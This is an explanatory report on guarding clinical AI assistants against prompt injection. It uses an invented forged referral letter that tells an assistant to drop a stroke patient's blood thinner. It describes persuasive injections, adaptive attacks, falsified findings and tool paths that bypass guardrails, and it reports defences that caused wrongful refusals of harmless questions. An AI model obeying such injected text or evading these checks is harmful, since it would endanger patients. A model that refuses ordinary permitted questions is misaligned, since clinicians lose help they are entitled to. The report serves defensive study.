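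The rule can also be put more formally. If eᵢ is the event at position i in the sequence, and m is a particular medication change, then:

writes(eᵢ, m) ⇒ there is some j < i for which eⱼ = Approval(clinician, m)

Kahani and colleagues' consent rule has the same structure but exempts purposes that don't require consent. They wrote their policy in Python for the running monitor, in Rego (a policy language that auditors can run with standard software), and in a form of logic for statements about time. The Python and Rego versions agreed on all 720 test sequences, and the Python and logic versions on all 400. This agreement shows that the programmers translated the policy consistently, but not that the policy was the right one.

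The medication rule also has a gap because it applies only to calls that change the medication list. The assistant can omit apixaban from the text of the summary without making such a call, and the physician might sign the summary.

### Choosing a response

A guardrail that finds a problem can respond in ways other than blocking it. The table shows how the main responses would work with the referral letter or the resulting medication change.

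| Response | Effect in the invented case | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The letter enters the context, perhaps with a flag for later checks | A missed injection reaches the model |
| Redact | Software removes the suspicious paragraph and keeps the rest | It may remove a genuine recommendation |
| Block | The assistant never receives the letter, or cannot make the change | The physician may lose real findings along with the false one |
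| Ask | The physician sees the proposed change and its source, and decides | Frequent questions interrupt work and may become routine clicks |
| Escalate | A security or governance team examines the letter | The discharge may have to wait |

Kahani and colleagues' monitor can forward an event, redact it or block it. When it redacts a tool call, it removes the unnecessary data and evaluates the call again. Ahmed and colleagues replace suspicious text in a user's message with a neutral placeholder. A visible placeholder would be especially useful in a clinical document, because a physician could see that something was missing and open the original.

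Their framework sends some doubtful answers to human review instead of blocking them. An answer that differs in meaning from the sample of normal ones, for example, may still be legitimate. In a hospital, the amount of review would depend heavily on the false-positive rate. Ahmed and colleagues report a rate of 4.8% on ordinary customer queries, which would mean about 350 false alarms a month at the volume of tasks that Duke's Scout handles. Clinical text might produce more or fewer, but even 350 would require staff to handle them.

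The checks add little delay. Kahani and colleagues' rules took a median of 1.8 microseconds per event to evaluate on an ordinary laptop, compared with tens to hundreds of milliseconds for a single model or tool call. Checks that use classifiers take longer. Ahmed and colleagues' framework added a median of 61.2 milliseconds to each turn of conversation. Running the same checks at each of an agent's 20 steps would add about 1.2 seconds. Asking a clinician takes far longer, because the request waits until someone reads it.

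### When the guardrail itself fails

Guardrails can crash, respond too slowly or produce a result that other software cannot interpret. Developers have to decide in advance whether requests will then go ahead unchecked (failing open) or be stopped (failing closed).

Failing open and failing closed can both harm a patient. Suppose the scanner for retrieved documents stops responding just as the assistant fetches the letter. If the guardrail fails open, the forged paragraph reaches the model unchecked. If it fails closed, the physician gets either no summary or one without the outside correspondence, which could include a drug allergy that only the referring clinic knew about.

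Kahani and colleagues advise failing closed when the software can't tell what type of data an event contains, and suggest considering it for high-risk data in general. Failing closed seems clearly right for the medication rule. If the log doesn't respond, the assistant can't change the list, but the physician can still do so directly in the record system with a little extra work.

Failing closed is harder to justify when the assistant is only reading, because in an emergency a delay in getting information to the clinician could be more dangerous than an unchecked summary. One compromise is to turn off the summary and give the clinician the original documents, with a notice that the assistant is unavailable. Hospitals can therefore set the behaviour for each action instead of choosing one policy for the whole tool. Neither Kahani and colleagues nor Goh and colleagues tested how either choice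 affects patient care.

An unnoticed failure is worse than an obvious outage, because the tool appears to work while its checks do nothing. To rule this out in their experiments, Toyoda and colleagues tested the control before each run by sending a request it was supposed to refuse. They continued only if the control refused it and recorded the refusal. A hospital could use the same test after every restart or software update.

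### Actions and tools outside the guardrail

A guardrail governs only the traffic that passes through it. Toyoda and colleagues studied how much of an agent's activity this leaves out by identifying 15 paths through which an agent can act and comparing eight arrangements of controls, including one with none. In their analysis, five of the paths were covered only by controls in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

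They also ran 15 test actions on working agent software while an independent sensor recorded what happened. One arrangement combined a gateway, which inspects traffic between the agent and its tools, with checks inside the agent's software. Under this arrangement, eight of the 15 actions still took effect without any check. The combination gave the controls more information about the actions they inspected, but it did not enable them to inspect the other eight.

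Kernel-level controls can in principle cover at least 13 of the 15 paths, but they record low-level operations, such as a program opening a file, without showing which tool call caused them. A rule about medication changes would be very hard to write in terms of these operations. The kernel-level product that Toyoda and colleagues tested also missed eight of the 15 actions, because it monitored only some of the operations it could have.

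These figures are for general-purpose agents, which can start programs and open network connections. A discharge assistant with a short, fixed list of tools should have fewer ways around its guardrail, so a hospital should not expect eight in 15 of its actions to bypass it. The test actions also covered only four of the 15 paths, and Toyoda and colleagues did not measure whether the controls made good decisions about what they inspected. Still, a hospital can reasonably ask a vendor to list every action the agent can take and show which ones the guardrail checks.

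A hospital's guardrail also doesn't protect tools the hospital doesn't know about. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health security and AI officials in which 72% said that AI tools or agents were being deployed without formal IT approval. *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026) adds the qualification "at least sometimes", which was apparently part of the question, so the figure doesn't mean that most tools lack approval. In the same survey, 28% of organisations had agents in production and another 44% were testing them.

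Staff also build tools themselves. *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 151 healthcare leaders in which seven in ten had found an AI-built tool handling patient data without the knowledge of IT or security staff. Nearly nine in ten said that security or compliance staff always or usually reviewed AI-written code that touched patient data before it went live. Both findings can be true because reviewers only examine code that someone submits. Companies that sell security products in this area commissioned both surveys, Imprivata the first and Paubox the second, so the results are better evidence that the problem is common than of its exact size.

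An incident in Ontario in 2024 shows how easily an unapproved tool can gain access to patient information. Bettelheim reports that an Otter meeting assistant joined a meeting of hospital physicians through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed discussions of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. Nobody had injected a prompt, but a guardrail around the hospital's approved tools would not have inspected the transcript or the email.

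Clinicians may also choose an outside tool because they find it useful. OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinical questions from the medical literature, had 952,008 US clinician users between January 2024 and June 2026. Monument Health, which operates in South Dakota and Wyoming, blocked OpenEvidence when it found that one of its doctors had put details from over 100 patients' charts into it, according to ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026). The hospital's chief information officer then faced objections to the block.

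If a physician pasted the forged referral letter into a tool like this and copied the answer into a note, the exchange would bypass the hospital's guardrail. The hospital's own assistant might later retrieve the false recommendation from the note.

Some hospitals are instead integrating such tools into their own systems. In December 2026, OpenEvidence began offering US hospitals free integration with their record systems (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). Integration could make the tool's traffic easier to inspect if the hospital can route it through its own guardrail, but it could also let the tool read more of the record, including any text an attacker has planted there.

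Simply banning outside tools may not work well. In *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, Petersson and Holmén (2026) analysed comments from a survey of 357 Swedish physicians conducted between December 2023 and January 2024. Physicians described using unauthorised tools for second opinions, documentation and messages to patients, both to reduce their workload and to make up for gaps in the hospital's own systems. The survey is almost three years old, but these motives are unlikely to have disappeared. If an approved assistant keeps blocking ordinary requests or is often unavailable, some users will probably take their questions, and their patients' data, to a tool the hospital doesn't monitor.

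## Detecting and removing injected text

A guardrail's detector judges whether a piece of text contains an injection, and it largely determines how often a clinical assistant blocks ordinary requests. A typical detector gives each passage a score and, if the score reaches a threshold that the developer has set, flags the passage for the guardrail to act on. Some newer detectors instead return a yes or no, or a copy of the text with the injection removed.

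### Thresholds and error rates

Two rates describe how well a detector works. The true-positive rate is the share of injections that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags:

true-positive rate = injections flagged ÷ all injections

false-positive rate = harmless inputs flagged ÷ all harmless inputs

The miss rate is the share of injections that get through, or 1 minus the true-positive rate.

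Lowering a classifier's detection threshold catches more injections but also flags more harmless text. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, measured this trade-off on 3,986 prompts, half of them attacks. When the threshold was set so that a RoBERTa classifier flagged 1% of the harmless prompts, it caught 10% of the attacks. It caught 31% at a 5% false-positive rate and 47% at a 10% rate. A vendor's detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

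### Pattern rules

The oldest detectors, like the first check in Ahmed and colleagues' chatbot, look for wording that often appears in attacks. Alzahrani (2026), in *PromptGuard a structured framework for injection resilient language models*, describes a filter that standardises spacing, case and punctuation and removes invisible characters, so that small changes don't hide a known phrase. The filter then rejects messages that break its syntax rules, such as those with badly nested brackets. Another check turns the message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, u, and compares it with the list for a known attack, a:

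similarity = (u · a) ÷ (‖u‖ ‖a‖)

The result is close to 1 when the two texts have similar meanings. If the result exceeds a threshold, the filter rejects the message or holds it for review.

Other rule sets score text by adding points. In Akinrele and Gowda's, an attempt to set aside earlier instructions adds 3.6 points and an attempt to disguise text adds 2.8. If both occur, the software adds another 2.0, for a total of 8.4. It raises an alert when two serious signals occur together and the total is at least 7, or when the total reaches 9 for any reason. It also subtracts points for some harmless contexts, such as a lesson about prompt injection. The output lists the rules that matched, so a reviewer can see why the software flagged the text.

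Munirathinam ran pattern rules on 8,276 attacks from three public collections. The rules caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to disregard its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of the subtler injections in documents, which lacked such wording. The injection in the invented referral letter is of the subtler kind. It tells the assistant to leave apixaban off the discharge list without mentioning earlier instructions or imitating a system message, so it would probably score zero under Akinrele and Gowda's rules.

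### Small trained classifiers

Developers can train a small language model to detect injected text, using examples of attacks and harmless text, instead of writing rules. Meta's free detector, Prompt Guard 2, is a common choice. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, it comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Meta trained the larger version on attacks in English and other languages. The smaller one stops slightly fewer attacks but suits developers who have little computing power and only English text.

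The classifier gives each passage a score between 0 and 1. In the example from Meta's *Prompt Guard*, a greeting scores 0.001 and an explicit attempt to override the model's instructions scores 1.000. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* describes a change to how the classifier splits text into tokens, which makes it harder to evade with broken-up words or extra spaces. Meta tested both versions on data from sources it had not used in training, and reports the share of attacks caught at a false-positive rate of 1%.

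The classifier can read only 512 tokens at a time, so Meta recommends splitting longer text into segments and scanning each one. This gives a long document more chances to cause a false alarm. If each harmless segment has a 1% chance of being flagged, a letter of four segments has about a 4% chance of at least one flag. For 40 segments of a patient's record, or about 20,000 tokens, the chance is 33%. These figures assume the segments are independent, but records repeat themselves, so the true chance would probably be lower. A hospital should ask whether a vendor's false-positive rate is per segment or per document.

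The results also depend heavily on the type of attack. Mozilla.ai's *Prompt Guard* page reports that Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.3% of the attacks in Gandalf, a collection from a game in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a password. It flagged only 3.2% of NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. But on a third collection, from the company deepset, its F1 score was 0.24 out of a possible 1. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. Since the classifier flagged so few harmless prompts in NotInject, the low score probably means it missed most of deepset's attacks.

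By contrast, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) found in *DataSentinel* that the first version of Meta's classifier caught every attack in one test but flagged 60% to 100% of harmless texts, depending on the task.

### A model trained to be hijacked

DataSentinel, the detector that Liu and colleagues built, doesn't classify the text at all. It gives the text to a small language model and checks whether the text distracts that model from a simple job. The software first picks a secret key of seven random characters. It tells the model to repeat the key and ignore whatever follows, then adds the passage under examination. If the key appears in the answer, the passage counts as clean. If the key is missing, the model has probably followed something in the passage instead, and the detector flags it. In symbols, with g for the model, d for the instruction, k for the key and x for the passage:

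flag x if k does not appear in g(d + x)

An ordinary model is not ideal for this job, because it sometimes repeats the key despite an injection and sometimes loses it when the text is harmless. In the team's tests, an untrained model missed up to 21% of attacks of one strong type and flagged up to 10% of harmless texts. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the model to be easier to hijack. In each round of training, a simulated attacker adjusts the injected text so that the model still repeats the key while the main application obeys the injection. The researchers then update the model to lose the key on those texts and keep it on clean ones:

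choose g to minimise: −(average loss on injected text) + β × (average loss on clean text)

The loss is small when the model's answer matches the key, and β sets the balance between the two aims. Three rounds took about three hours on one graphics processor, which cost 90 cents to rent. The model outputs only yes or no, so a hospital with too many false alarms would have to retrain it because there is no threshold to raise.

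Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on 35,700 injected texts across seven tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation. It missed at most 7% of attacks in any combination of tasks and flagged no more than 1% of clean texts. It did much worse against an adaptive attack in which the attacker's task matched the application's, missing 87% of attacks when both tasks were to judge whether a text was positive or negative. When the tasks match, the attacker can alter the data instead of giving a new instruction. The persuading paragraph about apixaban also changes the facts rather than the task, so DataSentinel would probably miss it.

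The near-perfect results also did not carry over to agents. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DataSentinel missed 48.8% of injected texts on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The researchers were testing a rival method, but three of them had also worked on DataSentinel, so they had little reason to understate its performance.

### Deleting the injected passage

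PromptArmor uses a second, ordinary large language model to detect injections. Each time an agent's tool returns a result, the software asks this model whether the result contains an injection. If the model finds one, it copies out the injected passage. The software then finds that passage in the original text, deletes it and gives the rest to the agent. Because the model may change spaces or punctuation when it copies, the software looks for the same words in the same order and allows any characters between them.

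Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor on 629 AgentDojo scenarios, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. They tried four styles of attack and counted a success if any of them led the agent to carry out every step the attacker wanted. Attacks succeeded in 54.5% of scenarios without a defence and in none with GPT-4.1 as the detector. GPT-4.1 missed 0.13% of injected texts and flagged 0.56% of clean ones. PromptArmor deletes only the injected passage, so the agent can continue its work. With o4-mini as the detector, agents finished the user's task and avoided the attacker's in 76.4% of attacked runs, up from 64.3% without a defence.

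PromptArmor has no numerical threshold, but the wording of its prompt similarly shifts the balance between missed injections and false positives. When Shi and colleagues used the term "prompt injection" without defining it, the older GPT-3.5, which didn't recognize the term, missed 60.2% of injected texts and flagged almost no clean ones. Adding a definition reduced the misses to 15.7% but raised the false-positive rate to 11.2%.

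Detection accuracy also depends on model size. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 62.6% of clean texts. With step-by-step reasoning, it missed 75.7% of the injected ones. The 32-billion-parameter version made almost no errors with or without reasoning. A hospital that runs the detector on its own computers to keep patient data on site may be tempted to use a model that is too small to detect injections reliably.

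The software could delete a genuine line, such as an allergy. Shi and colleagues measured whether agents completed their tasks, which might not reveal such a deletion. Their detector can also use the mismatch between an injection and the user's request. An order to send money is suspicious in a document that the user only wanted summarised, but an injected recommendation about apixaban is what a physician would expect to find while preparing a discharge.

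### Orders in clinical text

Clinical letters contain many legitimate orders, such as "stop warfarin five days before the procedure", and some look very much like attacks. When a plan changes, a specialist may tell the ward to ignore the previous instructions about warfarin. Akinrele and Gowda's rules would probably give that sentence the 3.6 points for an override, although this kind of update is the most important to include in a discharge summary.

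Weaker detectors raise false alarms even on ordinary text. Liu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B, a small general-purpose model, whether harmless passages contained injected instructions. It wrongly answered yes for 89% to 100% of them, depending on the task. PromptArmor's results show that a stronger model can do much better, but those results come from AgentDojo, whose clean texts, such as emails and bank transactions, contain far fewer instructions than a cardiology letter.

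Exempting orders about medicines would reduce the false alarms, but it would also let through the attacker's sentence, "leave apixaban off the discharge list". A haematologist could write the same words. Telling an attacker's instruction from a haematologist's requires knowing who wrote it, whom it addresses and whether it fits the patient, but most detectors receive only the text.

None of these research teams tested their detectors on real patient records, so the detectors' false-positive rates may not hold for referral letters. A hospital can measure its own rate by running a detector over a sample of past letters and having staff review whatever it flags.

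### Performance on unfamiliar inputs

In May 2026, Akinrele and Gowda published a comparison of how detectors perform when the text changes. They trained several on 694 prompts from three public collections, then tested them on 149 more prompts from the same collections and on three unfamiliar sets. The first unfamiliar set mixed harmful requests with ordinary ones, the second mixed injections with the harmless lookalikes from NotInject, and the third was the general injection set of 3,986 prompts. They repeated the training with three different selections of prompts. They also tested LLM Guard, a ready-made detector, without retraining it.

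The table shows the share of attacks each detector caught at a 5% false-positive rate. DeBERTa and RoBERTa are small language models that the researchers trained as classifiers. Meta built Prompt Guard 2 from models in the DeBERTa family.

| Detector | Familiar prompts | Harmful requests | Injections with harmless lookalikes | General injection set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 62% | 28% | 54% | 15% |
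| Similarity of meaning | 71% | 41% | 10% | 24% |
| DeBERTa | 94% | 52% | 60% | 29% |
| RoBERTa | 96% | 58% | 35% | 31% |
| RoBERTa with pattern rules | 96% | 59% | 44% | 31% |
| LLM Guard | 27% | 21% | 0.3% | 33% |

The two best classifiers caught more than 90% of attacks on familiar prompts but less than a third on the general injection set. No detector was best on every test set. LLM Guard ranked first on the general injection set but caught only one of the 339 injections in the set that included harmless lookalikes. A detector based on simple word frequencies did better than RoBERTa on that set.

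Some of these figures are uncertain. The familiar test had only 40 harmless prompts, so a 5% false-positive rate means two mistakes. DeBERTa's 60% is an average over three training runs with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points. The training set was also very small. A commercial detector trained on much more data might generalise better, although LLM Guard's results were just as uneven. The column on harmful requests is the least relevant to a hospital, because it mainly measures whether a detector recognises dangerous topics.

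The figures are generous in another respect, because Akinrele and Gowda used the correct answers in each test set to find the threshold that gave 5% false positives on that set. A hospital that used a threshold set on a vendor's data might get a very different false-positive rate. Akinrele and Gowda suspect that the detectors' scores become poorly calibrated on new text, so that a score of 0.9 no longer means the same level of risk, but they did not test this directly.

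Munirathinam saw a similar fall in performance with a detector that looks for sudden changes in writing style. Its F1 score was perfect on artificial test data but zero on 50 new business documents, 30 of which contained reworded injections. Together, this detector, pattern rules and a detector that matches text to known attacks caught 22 of the 30 injections.

### Attack success and severe harm in MPIB

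Catching an injection matters mainly because of what the model might otherwise tell a patient or clinician. The medical benchmark MPIB measures that outcome. Lee, Jang and Choi built its 9,697 cases from medical examination questions and questions about published research. Of these, 2,734 are harmless, 5,737 are borderline, 644 contain a direct injection in the user's question, and 582 contain an indirect injection in a retrieved document.

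Many of the retrieved injections aim to persuade by exaggerating evidence, hiding a contraindication or slightly changing a dose. One planted editor's note on a tuberculosis study advised against the home visits and phone calls that the study had found helpful. A small Qwen model repeated this advice, while the largest one detected that the note contradicted the study.

A language model acting as judge rates each answer from 0 (safe) to 4 (critical or catastrophic). Level 2 means that the answer could mislead, and level 3 that it could cause serious harm. The Clinical Harm Event Rate (CHER) is the share of attacked cases at or above a chosen level, k:

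CHERₖ = (1/N) × Σ 1[severity of answer i ≥ k]

N is the number of attacked cases, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition is true and 0 otherwise. Lee, Jang and Choi use level 3 for severe harm. Their attack success rate uses the same formula with level 2, so it doesn't measure whether the attacker got the intended result. The difference between the two rates is the share of answers at exactly level 2.

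This difference was small for direct injection and often large for retrieved injection. Without a defence, direct attacks on Qwen-2.5-72B had a success rate of 77.6% and a severe-harm rate of 65.7%. For retrieved attacks, the rates were 53.1% and 7.8%. Retrieved injection may look milder partly because the two types of attack were tested on different questions. All the direct attacks concern emergencies or medicines, while all the retrieved ones concern guidelines or general health information. Bad advice in an emergency is more likely to reach level 3, wherever the injection came from.

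### Four simple defences

Lee, Jang and Choi tested four defences on 13 general and medical models. The first is a system prompt that tells the model to prioritise its standing instructions over retrieved text. The second, an input guard, uses a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite the user's question, keeping the clinical content and removing the attacker's instructions. The third, a context sanitiser, does the same for retrieved documents. The fourth combines the input guard and the sanitiser.

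These can turn out very differently, as they did for Qwen-2.5-72B and Meditron-70B, a model trained on medical text. In the table, a wrongful refusal is a refusal to answer a harmless question.

| Defence | Qwen: severe harm, direct injection | Qwen: wrongful refusals | Meditron: severe harm, retrieved injection | Meditron: wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 3.1% | 53.1% | 16.0% |
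| Stronger system prompt | 67.2% | 3.4% | 48.4% | 33.3% |
| Input guard | 50.7% | 3.0% | 45.3% | 17.0% |
| Context sanitiser | 65.7% | 3.1% | 42.2% | 16.0% |
| Combined defence | 56.7% | 3.8% | 37.5% | 33.6% |

For Qwen, the input guard reduced severe harm from direct injection by 15 percentage points without apparently increasing refusals. Half of the attacked answers were still severely harmful, and no model had a lower rate with any of the defences. For Meditron, the combined defence reduced severe harm from retrieved injection by a similar amount, but the model then refused a third of harmless questions, and few clinicians would keep using a tool that did this.

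The context sanitiser appears to be the better choice for Meditron because it achieved most of the reduction with no extra refusals, but the harmless questions in the benchmark came without documents. The sanitiser does nothing in that case, so it could not have caused extra refusals. The test therefore did not measure how often the sanitiser would strip a genuine recommendation from a harmless letter.

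Rewriting can also turn safe answers into harmful ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, this happened to 14 answers after the input guard removed the patient description and left the injection. Lee, Jang and Choi describe the guard, the sanitiser and their combination as diagnostic tools, not as guardrails fit for production.

### Small numbers and an unreliable judge

MPIB has thousands of cases, but the defences faced only the 67 direct and 64 retrieved attacks in its test portion. Severe cases fell from 44 to 34 for Qwen and from 34 to 24 for Meditron, so each headline result is a net change of ten answers. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if ten answers improved and none got worse, but quite a plausible one if 20 improved and ten got worse. The published totals don't show which happened. The input guard lowered the severe-harm rate from direct injection for all 13 models, which makes chance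 a less likely explanation, but the 13 results aren't independent because every model faced the same 67 questions.

The judge is a bigger problem, because software could read its verdict in only 72.8% of 8,515 attacked cases. Lee, Jang and Choi used Qwen-2.5-72B, one of the models under test, as the judge. They counted every unreadable verdict as severe harm, on the grounds that a safety test should assume the worst. Their supplementary figures show that, of the 44 severe cases when Qwen was tested without a defence, the judge rated 34 as severe and gave no readable verdict on the other ten. With the input guard, the total fell to 34, but the figures don't show how many of those verdicts were unreadable. In principle, the whole reduction could come from more of the judge's replies being readable.

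Meditron's result is slightly more reliable. Of the 34 cases counted as severe without a defence, the judge actually rated 29 as severe. The combined defence reduced the total count to 24, so at least five fewer cases were rated severe. But Meditron's 94.0% severe-harm rate from direct injection is almost meaningless, because 53 of the 63 cases counted had unreadable verdicts.

Severity ratings differed widely between judges. On undefended direct attacks, the main judge rated 60% of Qwen-2.5-72B's answers as severe, excluding unreadable verdicts, while Qwen-2.5-32B and Mixtral-8x7B rated none of them as severe. The ranking of the 13 models was more stable with some judges, and Llama-3.1-70B's ranking closely matched the main judge's. Two physicians also rated 300 answers and agreed 97.3% of the time on whether the harm was severe. Lee, Jang and Choi point out that this shows the physicians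 were consistent but doesn't show that the judge was right. They advise against treating the absolute rates as definitive.

A smaller check in July 2026 tested three newer models. The input guard again reduced severe harm under direct injection, from 62.7% to 50.7% for GPT-5.5 and from 70.1% to 50.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither model gave a severely harmful answer to any of the 64 retrieved attacks, even without a defence, partly because they refused about 80% of the questions. GPT-5.5's attack success rate was still 40.6%, so at least 14 of its 64 answers counted as both a refusal and a successful attack. A refusal can still mislead, but a hospital that saw only the attack success rate might assume GPT-5.5 had followed the attacker's instructions in all of those cases.

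## Checking a recommendation against the patient's findings

A persuading injection, such as the forged paragraph about apixaban, is hard to detect because genuine letters contain many similar sentences. A detector sensitive enough to flag that paragraph would probably also flag much of the record.

Models also tend to treat text of this kind as true. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 model configurations on medical questions with an added false statement supporting a wrong answer. The statement changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 51.5% of cases on average. The rate was 69.5% when the statement looked like a guideline, discharge note or hospital procedure, but 18.5% when it appeared as the patient's own belief. Warning three of the models that the added text might be false lowered the rate by only 10 to 14 percentage points.

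A guardrail can instead check whether the patient's findings support the recommendation. In the invented case, none of the woman's findings supports stopping her blood thinner, no matter who recommended it. Girish Nadkarni of Mount Sinai, one of the researchers behind the altered discharge summaries, has called for safeguards that check medical claims before a tool presents them as fact. Sakib and colleagues built and tested such a check in October 2026.

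### Several agents, one record

Sakib and colleagues first compared single models with medical multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents take clinical roles, discuss a case and reach a joint decision. Some research systems already have this safeguard. The study tested two of them, MDAgents and MedAgents, using two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. MDAgents rates the complexity of each case and assigns it to one agent or a team. MedAgents selects specialist agents, which discuss every case until they agree.

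The main test used 591 questions from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing examination. Each attack added one passage to the patient's record that supported a randomly chosen wrong answer. Two of the eight attack types gave the model an order, and the other six used persuasion, such as an invented publication or a false consensus among specialists. The attack success rate was the share of the model's correct answers that switched to the attacker's chosen answer when the passage was added.

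Collaboration between agents gave little protection. With Qwen, attacks succeeded in 28.7% of cases against the single model, 26.8% against MDAgents and 21.7% against MedAgents. With Llama, attacks succeeded more often against MDAgents (60.9%) than against the single model (52.2%).

A majority vote among agents can't correct an error that most of them share. In these systems, every agent reads the same record, including any injection in it. In MDAgents with Llama, most of a team agreed on a wrong answer in about one in five records without an attack. With an injection, this happened in almost two-thirds of records, and the team nearly always chose the attacker's answer.

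The models often had enough medical knowledge to reject the injection. Sakib and colleagues took records in which a system had followed the injected text and asked the same model to compare that text with the patient's findings. The model rejected the text in 84% to 89% of these records, which suggested moving the comparison into a separate step.

### From findings to a second decision

The resulting check runs after the system makes its first decision. It requires no training and no access to the system's internals, so a hospital could in principle add it to a product it bought.

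A small model, the labeller, first reads the record and marks each sentence as an observation or an interpretation. Observations include symptoms, medical history, current medicines and test results, while interpretations include diagnoses, recommendations and instructions. Clinicians already separate their notes similarly in the common SOAP format (subjective, objective, assessment, plan). In the invented case, the woman's stroke, her normal blood count and her apixaban prescription are observations. The forged recommendation is an interpretation even though it is attributed to a cardiology team, because the labeller is instructed to mark a recommendation as an interpretation whoever reports it.

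A larger model, the screener, then takes the interpretations, the question and the system's decision, and checks whether any interpretation supports that decision or rules out an alternative. If none does, the decision stands and the process ends. Here the forged paragraph supports leaving out apixaban, so the record goes to the next step.

The checker receives the observations, the question and the interpretations, but not the system's decision. It assesses whether the observations and general medical knowledge justify each interpretation, and it is instructed to disregard the interpretation's claimed source. A ward note recommending apixaban to prevent another stroke should pass, but the forged paragraph should fail because nothing in the observations explains why the drug would no longer help.

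Finally, software removes the failed interpretations and the system decides again from what remains. The assistant would redraft the summary without the forged paragraph and probably keep apixaban.

Unless the findings are separated first, the injected text can serve as evidence for itself. When Sakib and colleagues removed the labeller and checked statements against the whole record, the false specialist consensus succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases instead of 10%.

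The method was designed for one question with one decision, but a discharge summary contains many decisions. A developer would probably have to run the check on each proposed medication change, including when the draft leaves out a drug.

### Results against the eight attacks

The table shows attack success rates for MDAgents on MedQA. The figures for instructing and persuading injections are averages over the attacks of each kind.

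| Defence | Qwen: all attacks | Qwen: instructing | Qwen: persuading | Llama: all attacks | Llama: instructing | Llama: persuading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 32% | 25% | 60.9% | 98% | 48% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 18.7% | 0% | 25% | 36.3% | 0% | 48% |
| DataSentinel | 18.3% | 8% | 22% | 37.0% | 14% | 45% |
| PromptArmor | 15.0% | 2% | 20% | 23.9% | 2% | 31% |
| Check against findings | 3.7% | 5% | 3% | 7.4% | 15% | 5% |

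Prompt Guard 2 stopped every instructing injection but had no effect on the persuading ones. Its overall rate, like DataSentinel's, makes it look more useful than a clinician would find it, because the system gave no answer when a record was flagged, and each unanswered question counted as a failed attack. PromptArmor lets the system answer but left many persuading injections in place.

The new check was much better against injections that persuade, but worse than Prompt Guard 2 and PromptArmor against injections that give orders. With Llama, 15% of the injections that gave orders still succeeded. Running a detector alongside the check therefore looks sensible, although Sakib and colleagues tested each defence on its own. Most of the check's misses came from the checker, which rejected 87% of the injected passages that reached it.

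On MedMisBench, the check lowered the success rate of attacks on MDAgents with Qwen from 26–36%, depending on the question set, to about 5%. PromptArmor flagged none of the injected texts in MedMisBench or in MPIB's retrieved documents.

The improvement was smaller on MPIB, where systems write free-text answers. The share of answers rated at least potentially misleading (level 2) fell from 26.5% to 14.1% for MDAgents with Qwen, and from 33.3% to 19.9% with Llama. Qwen3.8-27B was both the checker and the judge of these answers, which could have favoured the method. But the fall was similar for the Qwen system when OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the judge, with the number of harmful answers out of 582 dropping from 145 to 76.

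These results are for an attacker who writes the text once. In a test on 100 MedQA questions with Qwen, an adaptive attack succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases with the check, compared with 54% to 84% without it, so a hospital shouldn't rely on the 3.7% figure if an attacker can see the tool's answers and try again.

### Cost and the loss of good advice

On records without an injection, the check intervened about 1% of the time and changed 0.2% of correct answers. It used about 8,000 tokens per record, or roughly $2 per 1,000 records.

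The guardrail would probably intervene more often and need more computation in a hospital. The labeller makes a separate call for every sentence, and a patient's chart is far longer than an exam question. Charts also contain many more assessments and plans, so the screener would send more of them to the checker.

The more serious drawback is that the check also discards correct advice. Sakib and colleagues added true notes that were written like injected text but supported the right answer. For MDAgents with Qwen on MedQA, the notes raised accuracy from 89% to 98%, and the check reduced it to 93%. On the hardest set of questions, the notes raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, and the check reduced it to 52%.

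The checker tended to remove notes that the model couldn't confirm from its own knowledge. Of the removed notes whose loss led to a wrong answer, 92% were for questions that the system also got wrong without a note. The check therefore works worst when a specialist knows something the model doesn't, which is often why a physician consulted the specialist. A cardiologist's genuine decision to stop apixaban could fail the check in the same way as the forged one if the letter gave no reason.

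A partial remedy is to show the physician the doubtful passage instead of silently deleting it. Sakib and colleagues also suggest giving the checker access to trusted clinical sources. This has some indirect support from Zhou and colleagues, who lowered the attack success rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro from 81.5% to 16.1% on one difficult question set by giving the model a web search tool and requiring it to verify its sources. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still failed in 40.7% of cases, so access to sources helps only if the model can weigh them properly.

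### When the finding itself is false

The main gap is that the check treats every observation as true. Suppose the forged letter contained a false laboratory result showing a dangerously low platelet count, which would make bleeding more likely. The labeller would correctly mark the result as an observation, and the checker might then correctly conclude that it supported stopping apixaban, which would leave the patient without her protection against stroke.

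Sakib and colleagues say that their method does not cover falsified findings and that someone must check these at the source of the data. For the hospital's own tests, software can do this by taking the platelet count from the laboratory system instead of the letter. A scan from another hospital may be reported only in the letter, so staff would have to contact that hospital.

Data in a structured system can also be false. *Abusing the Internet of Medical Things* (2026) describes how an attacker could alter a patient's stored glucose readings, or change their timestamps so that they no longer reflect mealtimes. An insulin recommendation could then fit the recorded findings and still be dangerous.

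### Fixed checks on medication orders

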